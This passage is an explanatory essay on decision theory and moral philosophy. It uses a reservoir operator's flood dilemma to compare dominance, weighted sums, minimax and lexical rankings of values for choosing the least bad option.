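# Choosing the least bad action when every option harms some value

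## Choices in which every option harms something

A person faces the problem of the least bad action when every available option harms something they care about, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who both need it. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and information, treats this as a problem of comparing options. Moral philosophers also ask whether someone who picks the least bad option has acted rightly. A smaller body of work in computer science, on value-based argumentation, offers formal methods for weighing arguments for and against an action by the importance of the values they are based on.

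A reservoir operator in a flood wants to protect the safety of the residents and the livelihoods of the farmers, but every way of working the gates harms at least one of them. Release means opening the gates early, which keeps the water away from the houses but floods the fields. Hold means keeping them shut, which protects the fields but leaves the town in danger if the dam overflows. Split means letting out part of the water and holding back the rest. Late split is the same plan started some hours later for no reason. Each option has a harm score from 0 to 10 on each value, which measures how far the option sets that value back compared with the state before the flood.

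| Option | Harm to safety | Harm to livelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 9 |
| Hold | 8 | 1 |
| Split | 6 | 6 |
| Late split | 7 | 7 |

The numbers are invented for illustration, and the example leaves out uncertainty to keep things simple. A real dam operator would have a forecast and some probabilities, while this one knows exactly what each option will do. The choice is still hard, because the operator can foresee every outcome and not know what to do.

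### Values, baselines and options

A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake. The operator presumably cares about the gate motors too, but only because working gates protect people and crops, so the table has no column for the motors. Promoting a value means advancing it, and demoting a value means setting it back, both measured from a state of affairs called the baseline.

*Social Practices* (2022), a formal logic of shared routines such as taking children to school, defines the comparison. An action promotes a value if it leads to a state that is better than the present one according to that value, and demotes the value if the new state is worse. Each value has its own ordering of states, so the same action can promote safety and demote livelihoods without contradiction. The formula for promotion is slightly stricter than this wording suggests, because it requires every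 state the action could lead to to be better. An action that will probably help but might backfire therefore does not promote the value. This requirement does not affect the reservoir case, since each option there has a single outcome.

The baseline in that definition is the state just before the action. The table uses a slightly earlier baseline, the state before the flood. Changing the baseline can change which options count as harmful.

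It is easy to change baselines without noticing. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) models choices as states joined by actions, and labels some actions with a value they promote or demote. Cutting through a neighbour's garden demotes the neighbour's privacy, and crossing the road away from the crosswalk demotes the walker's own safety. The state beforehand can serve as the baseline for both. But walking along the ordinary path is labelled as *promoting* the neighbour's privacy, though the neighbour surely has no more privacy after that walk than before it. That label makes better sense as a comparison with the shortcut. The labels also carry no amounts, so they would show that Release and Hold both demote safety, but not that one does so by 1 and the other by 8.

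*Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021), which presents a system for moral reasoning about actions, gives a rival definition that does not compare states. An action promotes a value when performing it is in the spirit of the value, and demotes a value when performing it goes against that spirit. In the paper's example, Hal can save his own life by taking Carla's insulin. Taking it promotes Hal's life and might demote Carla's life and property. The paper does not treat promotion as merely an increase in the quantity of a value, with some reason. If Hal pays for the insulin in full the next day, Carla may be no poorer, yet many people would say that he still went against property. But spirit has no obvious units, so it is hard to know what it would mean for Release to be nine times as much against the spirit of livelihoods as Hold is. Harm scores like the operator's therefore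 fit the definition by outcomes, since people can at least try to measure lost harvests.

The option set is all the actions that the agent treats as open to it. Even if every option in the set harms something, an action the agent has not considered might not. For example, an operator who sees only four harmful options may have overlooked a disused quarry nearby that could take the overflow.

### Dominated options

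One of the four options can go without any argument about priorities. Option A dominates option B when A matches or beats B on every value and beats it on at least one. Writing h<sub>i</sub>(A) for the harm score of A on value i:

A dominates B if h<sub>i</sub>(A) ≤ h<sub>i</sub>(B) for every value i, and h<sub>i</sub>(A) < h<sub>i</sub>(B) for at least one value i.

Split scores 6 on both safety and livelihoods, while Late split scores 7 on both, so Split dominates Late split. No weighting of these two values gives a reason to prefer the delay.

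No such relation holds among Release, Hold and Split, because switching between any two of them reduces harm to one value and increases harm to the other. Release does seven points less harm to safety than Hold, but eight points more to livelihoods. Moving from Release to Split reduces harm to livelihoods by three points and increases harm to safety by five. Moving from Hold to Split reduces harm to safety by two points and increases harm to livelihoods by five.

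Dominance compares scores only within a column, so it does not matter whether a 6 for safety is as bad as a 6 for livelihoods, which the table does not show. The size of the gaps between scores does not matter either. Split would still dominate Late split if we squared every safety score.

Showing that one option dominates another requires a complete list of values. Suppose the delay gave the farmers time to put their case, and the operator cares about hearing them for its own sake. A third column would then favour Late split, and Split would no longer dominate it. The words "for no reason at all" in the description of Late split exclude hidden benefits of this kind.

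The verdict on an option also depends on which other options are available. If a jammed gate makes an immediate start impossible, Split is ruled out. Nothing then dominates Late split, because Release does worse on livelihoods and Hold does worse on safety. Late split, which was plainly a mistake when Split was available, becomes a serious candidate even though its own scores have not changed.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

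The operator may say afterwards that "there was no good option." This can mean that every option demoted some value, or that every option was worse overall than the status quo and the operator would have returned to it if possible. It can also mean that every option was morally wrong. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

A tenant's lease is ending, and she must move to one of two flats. One is much larger and brighter than her present home but costs a little more, so she would save less. The other is quiet and cheap but ten minutes further from her sister, whom she likes to see. Each flat is therefore worse than her present home for something she values. Yet she would gladly exchange her present home for either, and neither choice wrongs anybody. Of the three claims, only the claim that every option harms some value is true of her.

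The operator is worse off than the tenant. All four of the operator's options score above zero on both values and bring no gains, so each is worse overall than the state before the flood, however much safety matters relative to livelihoods. An option that is worse overall must also harm at least one value, at least if the listed values are all that count. The tenant's case shows that an option can harm a value without being worse overall.

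Harm scores alone cannot settle whether the operator does wrong whichever option they choose, because that depends on what the operator owes to whom. According to William E. Mann's review of M. V. Dougherty's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought* (2011), the book defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent has real and pressing obligations and cannot meet all of them. An operator with a duty to protect the town, but no duty to keep every field dry, could choose Release and fulfil every obligation while ruining a harvest. If the operator had also given the farmers a binding promise of dry fields, the same four rows might describe a dilemma, though philosophers disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist.

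Treating the claims as the same causes practical problems. An official who says there was no good option may be right about the harms and still have chosen Late split.

### The maxim of the lesser evil

The usual advice for such cases is to choose the lesser of two evils. The idea is ancient, although several of the texts that contain it do not present it as advice.

In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924 edition), Socrates gets his companions to agree that nobody who must choose between two evils will take the greater when he may take the lesser. This claim about human nature is part of his argument that people who choose badly do so out of ignorance. He argues that they lack an art of measurement for comparing pleasures and pains by size and nearness. His companions have already granted that the pleasant is good and the painful bad, which leaves a single scale to measure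 on. The operator has two columns and no agreement that puts them on a single scale.

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes virtue as a mean between two faults, such as too much anger and too little. Because the mean is extremely hard to hit, he advises taking the lesser evil as a second best and keeping away from the worse extreme. He illustrates this with a line of Homer about steering a ship clear of the surf. According to the notes to another translation of *Nicomachean Ethics* 2.9, the crew must avoid the whirlpool Charybdis, which would swallow them all, and pass nearer to the monster Scylla, who will devour only some. The same notes explain "the second best way to sail" as a proverb about taking to the oars when the wind fails. The old saying that Aristotle invokes therefore seems to be the one about sailing, and the lesser evil is his application of it. He has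 in mind faults in a person's own feelings and conduct, whereas the operator is weighing harms to other people. He also offers no procedure for ranking difficult cases, and thinks the decision rests with perception.

People also quote a sentence from Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* as a statement of the maxim. In it, Aristotle writes that a lesser evil counts as a good compared with a greater one, because it is more worthy of choice. He is discussing fair shares, and explaining why someone who accepts less than a fair share of a burden counts as taking too much, just as someone who takes more than a fair share of a benefit does.

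Spinoza's claim in the *Theologico-Political Treatise* is closer to Plato's. He calls it a universal law of human nature that everyone chooses whichever of two evils they *think* is lesser, though they may judge wrongly. An operator who picks Hold and one who picks Release can both obey that law, if each believes their choice is the lesser evil. Spinoza also argued that a person guided by reason should pursue the lesser evil, because what people call the lesser evil is then really a good.

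According to Mann, the medieval commentators on Gratian's *Decretum*, a twelfth-century collection of church law, thought that nobody needed the maxim because at least one available option is always permissible. On their view, he says, the maxim is a "devil's gambit" that encourages people to think they may sometimes choose evil. In one of their cases, a man is hiding a fugitive when an enemy asks where the fugitive is. Telling the truth would betray the fugitive, and these writers held that lying is always a sin. Their answer is that he can refuse to say anything. This is a good point, since the apparent dilemma came from leaving silence off the list of options. But it does little to help the operator, because the commentators were refusing to choose sin, and the operator's table lists harms, which may or may not involve sin. The table also already includes the option closest to silence,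 Hold.

### What remains to decide

The advice to choose the lesser evil is sound, but the operator can't use it without knowing which evil is the lesser, and dominance has ruled out only Late split. Moving from Hold to Release reduces harm to safety by seven points and increases harm to livelihoods by eight. Subtracting one figure from the other would assume that a point of harm to safety is as bad as a point of harm to livelihoods, and nobody has yet given a reason to think so. The operator needs either a defensible rate of exchange between safety and livelihoods or a way of choosing that doesn't require one.

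The operator also has to decide how long to keep comparing options. The four rows simplify the choice. Real gates open by degrees, so there may be hundreds of settings and starting times between Release and Hold, and the water rises while the operator examines them. The operator may not need to find the least bad of them all. An option that keeps both harms within some limit might be enough, but then somebody has to explain where the limit comes from and what to do if no option meets it.

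A farmer whose field is under water will want a reason. The operator might say that this did the least harm in total, or that nothing else would have kept the town safe. The second reason doesn't involve adding up harms, but it depends on whether the operator's list of options was complete. The farmer could accept every number in the table and still reject the first reason by asking why the total should matter when one group bears nearly all of it, or the second by asking why nobody looked at the quarry.

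## Weighing harms in a single sum

One way for the operator to finish the comparison is to put both columns on a single scale and add them up. Give each value i a positive weight w<sub>i</sub>, multiply each harm score by the weight of its value, and total the results for each option:

S(A) = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub>(A) + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>(A) + … + w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>(A)

The weighted-sum rule is to choose the option with the lowest total. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles every total without changing their order. The weights can therefore add up to 1, so the operator needs just one number, w for safety, which leaves 1 − w for livelihoods. With equal weights, Release comes to 5, Hold to 4.5, Split to 6 and Late split to 7, so the operator should keep the gates shut under this rule, but the result is a good reason to do so only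 if equal weights are right.

### What a weight measures

Giving safety and livelihoods equal weight means treating one point of harm to safety as exactly as bad as one point of harm to livelihoods. This is different from claiming that safety and livelihoods are equally important. If safety has weight w and livelihoods have weight 1 − w, reducing harm to safety by one point makes up for w/(1 − w) extra points of harm to livelihoods. A weight of 0.8 on safety therefore means accepting up to four extra points of harm to livelihoods to avoid one point of harm to safety. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this kind of rate a "value trade-off", which specifies how much gain on one objective compensates for a given loss on another.

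The rate depends on the units. If the safety column ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, each point would be a tenth as bad and need a tenth of the weight relative to livelihoods, even though people would care about the town just as much. This is why Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, think it makes no sense to set weights by asking which attribute is more important.

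People asked to rate the importance of values directly seem to give the wrong weights. When each scale runs from the worst available outcome to the best, a value should get a larger weight if the options differ more on it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which the weights people gave by rating importance directly did not change with the range. An operator who calls safety "twice as important" might well say the same whether the options differed by a few flooded cellars or by the flooding of half the town.

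A better way to find the weights is to ask about a particular exchange. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing between offices, one of which has a shorter commute than the others but is close to only 70% of his clients. They ask how much that percentage would have to rise to make up for five extra minutes of travel, and suppose that he answers eight points. Similarly, we could ask the operator whether cutting harm to safety from 8 to 1 would be worth raising harm to livelihoods from 1 to 9. If the two changes exactly cancel out, then 7w = 8(1 − w), and the weight on safety, w, is 8/15, or about 0.53.

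Bouyssou and Pirlot then ask the consultant the same question starting from 78% of clients instead of 70%, and suppose that he now wants ten points for the same five minutes. No fixed weight on the raw percentages fits both answers. The remedy is to convert each measurement into a value score, using a curve if necessary, and then add the scores. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, gives the example of office space, where extra floor area matters a lot at first and much less beyond about 250 square metres. The operator's sum relies on the assumption that somebody has already done this conversion, so that going from 8 to 9 on safety is no worse than going from 1 to 2. That is a strong assumption, and the result for Split depends on it.

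### When a sum can represent preferences

Even with well-made scales, some preferences cannot be represented by any sum. The main condition for a sum is that every group of values is preferentially independent of the others. This means that the agent's ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group stays the same, whatever levels the other values are fixed at.

It is easy to find criteria that are not independent. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that most gourmets want red wine with beef and white with fish, so they cannot score the wine without knowing the main course. The British manual's example is a trifle, whose appeal depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge as well as the amount of each. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call the failure to find independent criteria "a serious trap for the unwary analyst".

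The operator could fall into the trap by dividing the livelihoods column in two, one for the upper village's harvest and one for the lower village's. If one harvest survives, the villages can share it, but if both fail everybody goes hungry. Suppose saving the upper harvest causes a safety harm of 5 and losing it causes a safety harm of 3. The operator lets the upper harvest go if the lower one is safe, because food that the neighbours can supply is not worth two more points of safety harm, but saves it if the lower one is already lost. No sum with a separate term for each harvest can reproduce these choices, because the lower village's term is the same for both options and cancels, so the same option comes out ahead whether or not the lower harvest survives.

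Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. The manual's first suggestion is to merge criteria that depend on each other, and here a single column for the food supply does remove the problem. But this is weak evidence for the sum, because anyone can rescue it from any counterexample by merging enough columns. Taken far enough, merging leaves a single column headed "overall badness", which gives the operator no help.

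The economist Gerard Debreu worked out when independence is enough to guarantee a sum. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) states his theorem as follows: an additive function can represent a preference order if and only if every group of attributes is independent of the rest. That statement omits a qualification that affects the operator, who has only two values. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that, given a complete and transitive ranking and some technical conditions on the scales, independence is enough when three or more values make a difference, but not when only two do.

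When there are only two values, independence is too weak to guarantee that harms can be weighed in a single sum. It requires only that less harm to safety is better when harm to livelihoods stays the same, and vice versa. An operator might add the two scores and then add the larger one again to give the larger harm extra weight. This ranking satisfies independence, but no sum of a safety term and a livelihoods term can reproduce it. With safety written first, (2, 2) and (0, 3) both score 6, while (4, 2) and (0, 5) both score 10. If such a sum matched the ranking, subtracting one of these equalities from the other would make (2, 5) and (4, 3) equally bad, but they score 12 and 11.

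The extra requirement that rules this out is the Thomsen condition, named after a geometer whose theorem Debreu used. Debreu (1983), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a reprint of a 1960 paper, describes the theorem as answering when a continuous stretching of the plane can turn three families of curves into three families of parallel straight lines. For the operator, the three families are the lines of equal harm to safety, the lines of equal harm to livelihoods and the curves of equal overall badness. If the stretching is possible, the operator can relabel the two axes so that overall badness is the sum of the two harms.

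*Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), the manuscript of what became the standard textbook, sets out theories and procedures for applying such ideas. According to the British manual, analysts who follow them do not assume that people arrive with coherent preferences, and the questions about trade-offs are supposed to help people form them. This makes the conditions easier to satisfy, but it also means that the interview partly shapes the final weights.

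### Moving the baseline

A critic might prefer to measure harm from what would happen if nobody touched the gates, rather than from the state before the flood. For the weighted sum this makes no difference, and the proof is short. Suppose the new baseline is c<sub>i</sub> points worse than the old one on value i. Every option's harm score on that value then falls by c<sub>i</sub>, and the new total for any option A is

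Σ w<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>(A) − c<sub>i</sub>) = Σ w<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>(A) − Σ w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>

The last term does not depend on A, so changing the baseline subtracts the same constant from every option's total. The same option therefore still has the lowest total.

If the critic takes Hold as the baseline, Hold scores 0 on both values, Release scores −7 on safety and 8 on livelihoods, and Split scores −2 and 5. A negative harm score means the option promotes the value. With equal weights, the totals are now 0.5 for Release, 0 for Hold and 1.5 for Split, each 4.5 lower than before. Hold now looks like an option that harms nobody, but its lead over Release is still half a point. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare this with dates and durations, since a calendar can start in any year without changing how long anything lasts.

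The proof depends on giving improvements negative scores. Suppose an official takes Hold as the baseline and counts harms but scores every improvement as zero. Hold then totals 0 and wins whatever the weights are, because the seven points of safety that Release would gain are not counted. In the original table, a weight of 0.7 on safety gives Release 3.4 and Hold 5.9, so Release wins easily. The same problem can arise if the official counts improvements at less than their full size. The proof also requires a single baseline for all the options, so the shifting baselines in the example of the neighbour's garden would be a problem here.

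So "choose the least bad option" and "choose the best option" are the same instruction for anyone who uses this rule. Compared with a baseline so bad that it scores 10 on both values, Release promotes safety by 9 and livelihoods by 1, Hold promotes them by 2 and 9, and Split promotes each by 4. With equal weights the gains are 5, 5.5 and 4, so Hold is the best option for the same reason that it was the least bad one. Calling an option "least bad" implies that all the options are disappointing compared with something, which may be worth knowing but does not change the choice. Any real difference between the two instructions has to come from another way of combining harms, a threshold, a ranking with gaps in it, or a moral limit on how people may do harm.

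### An option that no weights select

With weight w on safety, Release totals 9 − 8w and Hold totals 1 + 7w. Split totals 6 and Late split totals 7, whatever the value of w.

| Weight on safety | Release | Hold | Split | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 6 | Hold |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6 | Hold |
| 8/15 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 6 | Hold and Release tie |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 6 | Release |

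Hold wins when w is below 8/15, and Release wins when w is above it. Split, the compromise, never wins, even though no option in the table dominates it. It beats Release only when w is below 3/8 and beats Hold only when w is above 5/7, so it can't beat both at the same weight.

A graph with harm to safety on the horizontal axis and harm to livelihoods on the vertical axis shows why. Release is at (1, 9), Hold at (8, 1) and Split at (6, 6). For any given weights, the points with the same total form a straight line sloping down to the right, and lines nearer the bottom left have lower totals. Applying the rule means sliding such a line up from the bottom left until it touches an option. Split lies above and to the right of the segment from Release to Hold, so the line reaches Release or Hold first, whatever its slope. A compromise that harms both values equally would be touched first for some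 weights only if each harm scored below 71/15, or about 4.73.

This problem is familiar in engineering design, where people use weighted sums to search for good compromises. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for such searches, uses the standard term "unsupported" for an option like Split, which no other option dominates but no weights select. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that when the possible compromises form a curve that bulges away from the ideal outcome, a weighted sum finds only the two ends. The textbook therefore describes the method as risky when the curve's shape isn't known in advance. If the reservoir's many intermediate gate settings followed such a curve, raising the weight from 0.53 to 0.54 would change the choice from keeping the gates shut to opening them fully.

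A defender of the rule can argue that its inability to recommend the compromise, Split, is not a defect, because Split is unreasonable if the scores are accurate. Preferring Split to Hold means accepting five more points of harm to livelihoods to avoid two points of harm to safety, so a point of harm to safety must count at least 2.5 times as much as a point of harm to livelihoods. Preferring Split to Release means accepting five more points of harm to safety to avoid three points of harm to livelihoods, so a point of harm to safety can count at most 0.6 times as much. No single rate meets both conditions, so somebody who prefers Split to both other options is using two different rates.

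The defence assumes that each extra point of harm is equally bad all the way up the scale, which many people would deny. They might think the step from 8 to 9, where houses start to collapse or farms go bankrupt, is far worse than the step from 1 to 2. Squaring every score is a crude way to represent this view. Split then wins, but only for weights between 5/9 and 9/16. If the scores are cubed instead, Split wins even with equal weights, totalling 216 against 256.5 for Hold and 365 for Release. Both methods still use weighted sums. Changing the weights alone couldn't select Split, because a weight multiplies every score on a scale by the same factor, and Split wins only if higher scores count disproportionately more. An operator who feels strongly that Split is right should therefore reconsider the harm scores before giving up on addition. The operator could also stop adding and compare only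 each option's largest harm, which also favours Split.

### Tossing a coin between Release and Hold

Another alternative to Split, not in the table, is for the operator to toss a fair coin and choose Release on heads and Hold on tails. The expected harm to safety is then (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5, and the expected harm to livelihoods is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Split scores 6 on both. The coin toss therefore dominates Split in expected harm, as does any biased coin that gives Release a probability between 2/7 and 5/8.

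On the graph, the coin toss is the midpoint of the segment from Release to Hold, and other probabilities give the other points on the segment. So the coin toss beats Split for the same reason that no weights select Split. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) states that, in general, the options that weighted sums can miss are those that a mixture of other options dominates.

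But 4.5 and 5 are averages, and no possible flood would cause those harms. After the toss, the gates are either open or shut, and the harm is either 9 to livelihoods or 8 to safety. Both are worse than any harm anyone suffers under Split.

If the operator faced a hundred similar floods, tossing the coin each time would bring the average harms close to 4.5 and 5, while choosing Split each time would keep them at 6. The expected figures are therefore a reasonable guide to a long-term policy if the same people are affected each time and can recover between floods. Neither condition is likely to hold for a town that floods once in a generation.

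Adding up certain harms also differs from averaging uncertain ones. Compare the coin toss with a second gamble that has an even chance of harms (1, 1) or (8, 9). Each value faces the same odds in both gambles, so the expected harms are identical. Yet many people would prefer the first because it rules out losing the town and the harvest together, and others would prefer the second for its chance of escaping almost unharmed. Indifference between all such pairs is called additive independence. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) describes it as much stronger than the usual independence conditions, and shows that a utility function for health and wealth can violate it. Bouyssou and Pirlot likewise treat certain and uncertain outcomes as separate problems. Any increasing transformation of the total ranks certain outcomes in the same order, but it may rank gambles differently.

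So expected harm does not settle the matter by itself. How much this helps Split depends on what the operator already thinks about the two severe outcomes. If the operator accepts the scores and gives safety a weight between 3/8 and 5/7, Release and Hold are both better than Split. Tossing a coin between them will then give a better result than Split either way, so disliking risk is no reason to choose Split. With a weight of 0.8, Hold totals 6.6 and is worse than Split, so tossing the coin risks a worse result. But an operator with that weight should choose Release without tossing a coin, because it totals only 2.6.

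In general, the coin's expected total is the average of the totals for Release and Hold, so it can never be lower than the smaller of the two. But the coin has a lower expected total than Split for every possible weight, which is not true of Release or Hold alone. That is an argument against Split for somebody who trusts the scores but has no idea what the weights should be. It doesn't work for somebody who thinks that a 9 is far more than nine times as bad as a 1, because for them 4.5 and 5 are averages of the wrong numbers.

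### Is it right to add harms up?

The best practical argument for the sum is that other people can check it. The British manual describes an analysis that ranked five possible sites for storing American nuclear waste. The federal department in charge then announced that it would investigate the sites ranked first, third and fifth. There can be good reasons for not taking the top three, such as avoiding the cost of studying two very similar sites, so Keeney looked for the best combination of three. His answer still left out the fifth. Opponents filed 46 lawsuits, and a congressional investigation supported the analysis and found fault with the department's decision process. The department's choice would have been much harder to challenge without any scores. The weights can still be wrong even when they are clearly recorded. A later review of the affair called for including interest groups'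 objectives and having independent experts check the work.

Using a single rate of exchange also prevents combinations of choices that do more harm than necessary to every value. Suppose two equally bad floods hit the same valley. In the first, the operator chooses Split over Hold to protect the town a little better, and in the second, chooses Split over Release to protect the farmers. Each choice may seem sensible, but together they cause harms of 12 to safety and 12 to livelihoods, whereas Hold in the first flood and Release in the second would have caused 9 and 10. The operator would have avoided this by using the same weights for both floods. However, this comparison adds harms across floods. A farmer who could survive two bad years but not one ruinous year would have good reason to prefer Split both times, even though the total harm to livelihoods is 12 rather than 10.

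The sum also counts every harm. Any increase in a score raises the total, so the operator cannot ignore the farmers' losses just because the town is in greater danger. Critics object that enough small benefits can therefore make up for a severe harm. *Surrogate Weight Research* calls such methods compensatory, because good performance on one criterion can offset poor performance on another. Suppose that safety has a weight of 0.5 and that ten minor values, such as boating and the view from the hotel, have weights of 0.05 each. An option that raises harm to safety by seven points adds 3.5 to the total. If it also reduces harm to each minor value by eight points, it subtracts 4, so its total is lower and it ranks as the better choice.

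One reply is that a sum does not have to let gains on one value make up for every harm to another. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm deciding whether to invest in software or in cocaine, and note that the additive model can hold even if no amount of profit would make up for the damage to the firm's image. This is possible because a scale can have a maximum. In the operator's original table, harm to livelihoods can never change by more than ten points, so once the weight on safety is above 10/17, no improvement in livelihoods can compensate for raising harm to safety from 1 to 8. But this protects only against large harms, and the protection weakens as the list of values grows, as the boating example shows. The manual offers a more direct solution: reject any option that falls below a minimum standard before adding anything up. The protection then comes from the standard, which somebody has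 to justify.

The weights are also hard to justify. Bouyssou and Pirlot admit that the most rigorous method of finding them relies on judgements about imaginary options, that early mistakes spread to later answers, and that several cognitive biases may affect the results. They add that analysts seldom use this method. Keeney lists twelve common mistakes in setting trade-offs and suggests how to avoid them, but avoiding them does not show that a farmer and a resident ought to accept the same rate.

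In the reservoir case, the operator needs to know only whether w is above or below 8/15, that is, whether seven points of safety matter more than eight points of livelihoods. If the mayor would put w anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and the engineers anywhere from 0.55 to 0.7, both ranges lie above 8/15, and they can open the gates without agreeing on a number. If the farmers' representative insists on 0.4, the sum cannot settle the disagreement, and both Release and Hold remain possible until somebody finds a way to choose with a range of acceptable weights.

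## Limiting the worst harm and ranking the values

Release ruins the farmers and Hold endangers the town, and no choice of weights makes the sum select anything between them. An operator who finds both results unacceptable can stop adding and look only at the largest harm each option causes:

M(A) = max{h<sub>1</sub>(A), h<sub>2</sub>(A), …, h<sub>n</sub>(A)}

The minimax rule is to choose the option for which this number is smallest. It is 9 for Release, 8 for Hold, 6 for Split and 7 for Late split, so the operator should choose Split. Late split comes second, ahead of Hold and Release, the two options that the sum could select. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a similar rule for choosing under uncertainty. In his version, each column stands for a possible state of the world, and the agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

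Minimax cannot separate options that have the same largest harm. Suppose the operator could run pumps during the split and cut the harm to livelihoods from 6 to 3. With safety written first, Split with pumps scores (6, 3) and dominates Split at (6, 6), but the largest harm is 6 in both cases. The leximin rule breaks such ties by comparing the next largest harm. The operator sorts each option's scores from largest to smallest, compares the largest first, and moves to the next only if those are equal. Here the operator chooses Split with pumps because its second score is 3 rather than 6. Leximin never selects a dominated option. If A dominates B, then A's largest score is no higher than B's largest, A's second largest is no higher than B's second largest, and so on, with at least one of them lower.

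Leximin helps only with exact ties. Both rules choose (6, 6) over (6.1, 0), so they flood the fields to reduce the harm to safety by a tenth of a point. A defender can reply that nobody measures flood damage that precisely, so a sensible operator would treat 6 and 6.1 as equal. But both rules also choose (6, 6) over (7, 0), where the difference in safety is real and the farmers suffer six points of harm to reduce the harm to safety by one.

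Whether the operator should toss a coin between Release and Hold depends on whether the aim is to limit expected harm or the harm that actually occurs. A coin that gives Release a probability of 7/15 brings the expected harm to each value down to 71/15, about 4.73, so minimax applied to expected harms selects the coin over Split. But people who want to limit the worst harm presumably mean the harm that somebody ends up suffering, and minimax applied to that harm still selects Split.

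### Weighting the largest harm

The operator can combine minimax with weights by multiplying each score by the weight of the value it measures harm to, then finding the largest weighted score for each option. The results below use a weight of w for safety and 1 − w for livelihoods.

| Weight on safety | Release | Hold | Split | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | Hold |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Split |
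| 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4.2 | Release |

Split wins whenever w is between 3/7 and 3/5. Late split never wins, because its largest weighted score is always 7/6 of Split's.

Every undominated option has some weights that select it in this way, which is untrue of weighted sums. To see why, take any undominated option A and give each value the weight 1/h<sub>i</sub>(A). All of A's weighted scores are then exactly 1. Another option can have a largest weighted score of 1 or less only if it matches or beats A on every value. Since nothing dominates A, such an option must have the same scores as A. (If A scores 0 on some value, a very large weight on that value does the same job, as long as the list of options is finite.)

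On the graph with harm to safety on the horizontal axis, the options whose largest weighted harm is no more than a given amount fill a rectangle with one corner at the origin. As the rectangle grows, its far corner can reach Split before its sides reach Release or Hold, but a straight line moving out from the origin can't reach Split first.

This helps someone searching for compromises, but it makes the rule a poor defence of any particular one. An official who has already settled on an option can work backwards to weights that select it, as long as no other option dominates it. The weights therefore need a justification that doesn't refer to the option they select.

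### What minimax needs from the scores

Suppose a new official scores harm to livelihoods from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10. Release now scores (1, 18), Hold (8, 2), Split (6, 12) and Late split (7, 14). The largest harms are 18, 8, 12 and 14, so minimax selects Hold, even though the actual harms to the farmers and the town haven't changed. Somebody using a weighted sum would notice the new units and halve the weight on livelihoods. Plain minimax has no weights, so somebody using it may not realise that comparing a 6 in one column with a 6 in the other already treats them as equally bad.

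Minimax also needs less information than the sum because it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between levels of harm. If the operator squares every score in the original table, the largest harms become 81, 64, 36 and 49, and Split is still the minimax choice. The operator only has to judge which levels of harm are worse than which, across both columns. One way to do this could be to ask questions such as whether it would be worse for a quarter of the houses to flood or for half the harvest to fail.

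The baseline also affects minimax, although it made no difference to the sum. If harm is measured from Hold instead of from the state before the flood, the largest harms are 8 for Release, 5 for Split, 6 for Late split and 0 for Hold, so minimax selects Hold. Minimax will select any undominated option used as the baseline, because that option does no harm relative to itself and every option with different scores is worse on at least one value. An operator who applies minimax and measures harm from whatever is already happening will therefore always continue with the current option unless another dominates it.

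### Putting the values in order

An operator may not know whether a 6 for safety is as bad as a 6 for livelihoods, but still be sure that safety comes first. A lexical ranking uses only this order of importance. The operator compares the options on the most important value and turns to the next value only to break ties. Release wins if safety comes first, and Hold wins if livelihoods come first, each with a score of 1 on that value. Split cannot win either way because it isn't the best option on any single value.

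Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking here, even if the operator doubles the livelihoods scale, squares it, or replaces it with a list of outcomes from best to worst. The drawback is that a trivial gain in safety outweighs any loss of livelihood. If an old canal could carry the water away with harms of (1.1, 0), an operator who puts safety first would still choose Release at (1, 9) and flood the fields.

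One response is to treat small differences in safety as ties. Suppose the operator ignores gaps of up to half a point and compares three plans, scored by harm to safety and then harm to livelihoods: A (1.0, 9), B (1.4, 5) and C (1.8, 1). A and B tie on safety, so the operator prefers B, which does less harm to livelihoods. For the same reason, the operator prefers C to B. But A and C differ by 0.8 on safety, so the operator prefers A to C. Whichever plan the operator picks, they prefer another. Sorting safety scores into fixed bands, such as 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, prevents this cycle, but then a difference between 1.99 and 2.01 can decide the choice while one between 0 and 1.99 is ignored.

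A lexical ranking that puts safety first still sets a rate of exchange between safety and livelihoods, although people sometimes like such rankings because they seem to avoid one. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a weighted sum with a weight above 10/11 on safety gives exactly the same ranking, because one point of safety then outweighs all ten points of livelihoods. The operator has therefore chosen a rate of more than ten to one. That rate may be reasonable between the town's safety and the view from the hotel, but it is much harder to defend between the town's safety and the farmers' living.

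Uncertainty makes a strict ranking of values harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the worry that tiny probabilities of violating a very weighty moral constraint could dominate a decision. Almost every setting of the gates slightly changes somebody's chance of drowning. If safety comes strictly first and every such chance counts, the fields will almost never affect the operator's decision.

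### Harms to people and harms to values

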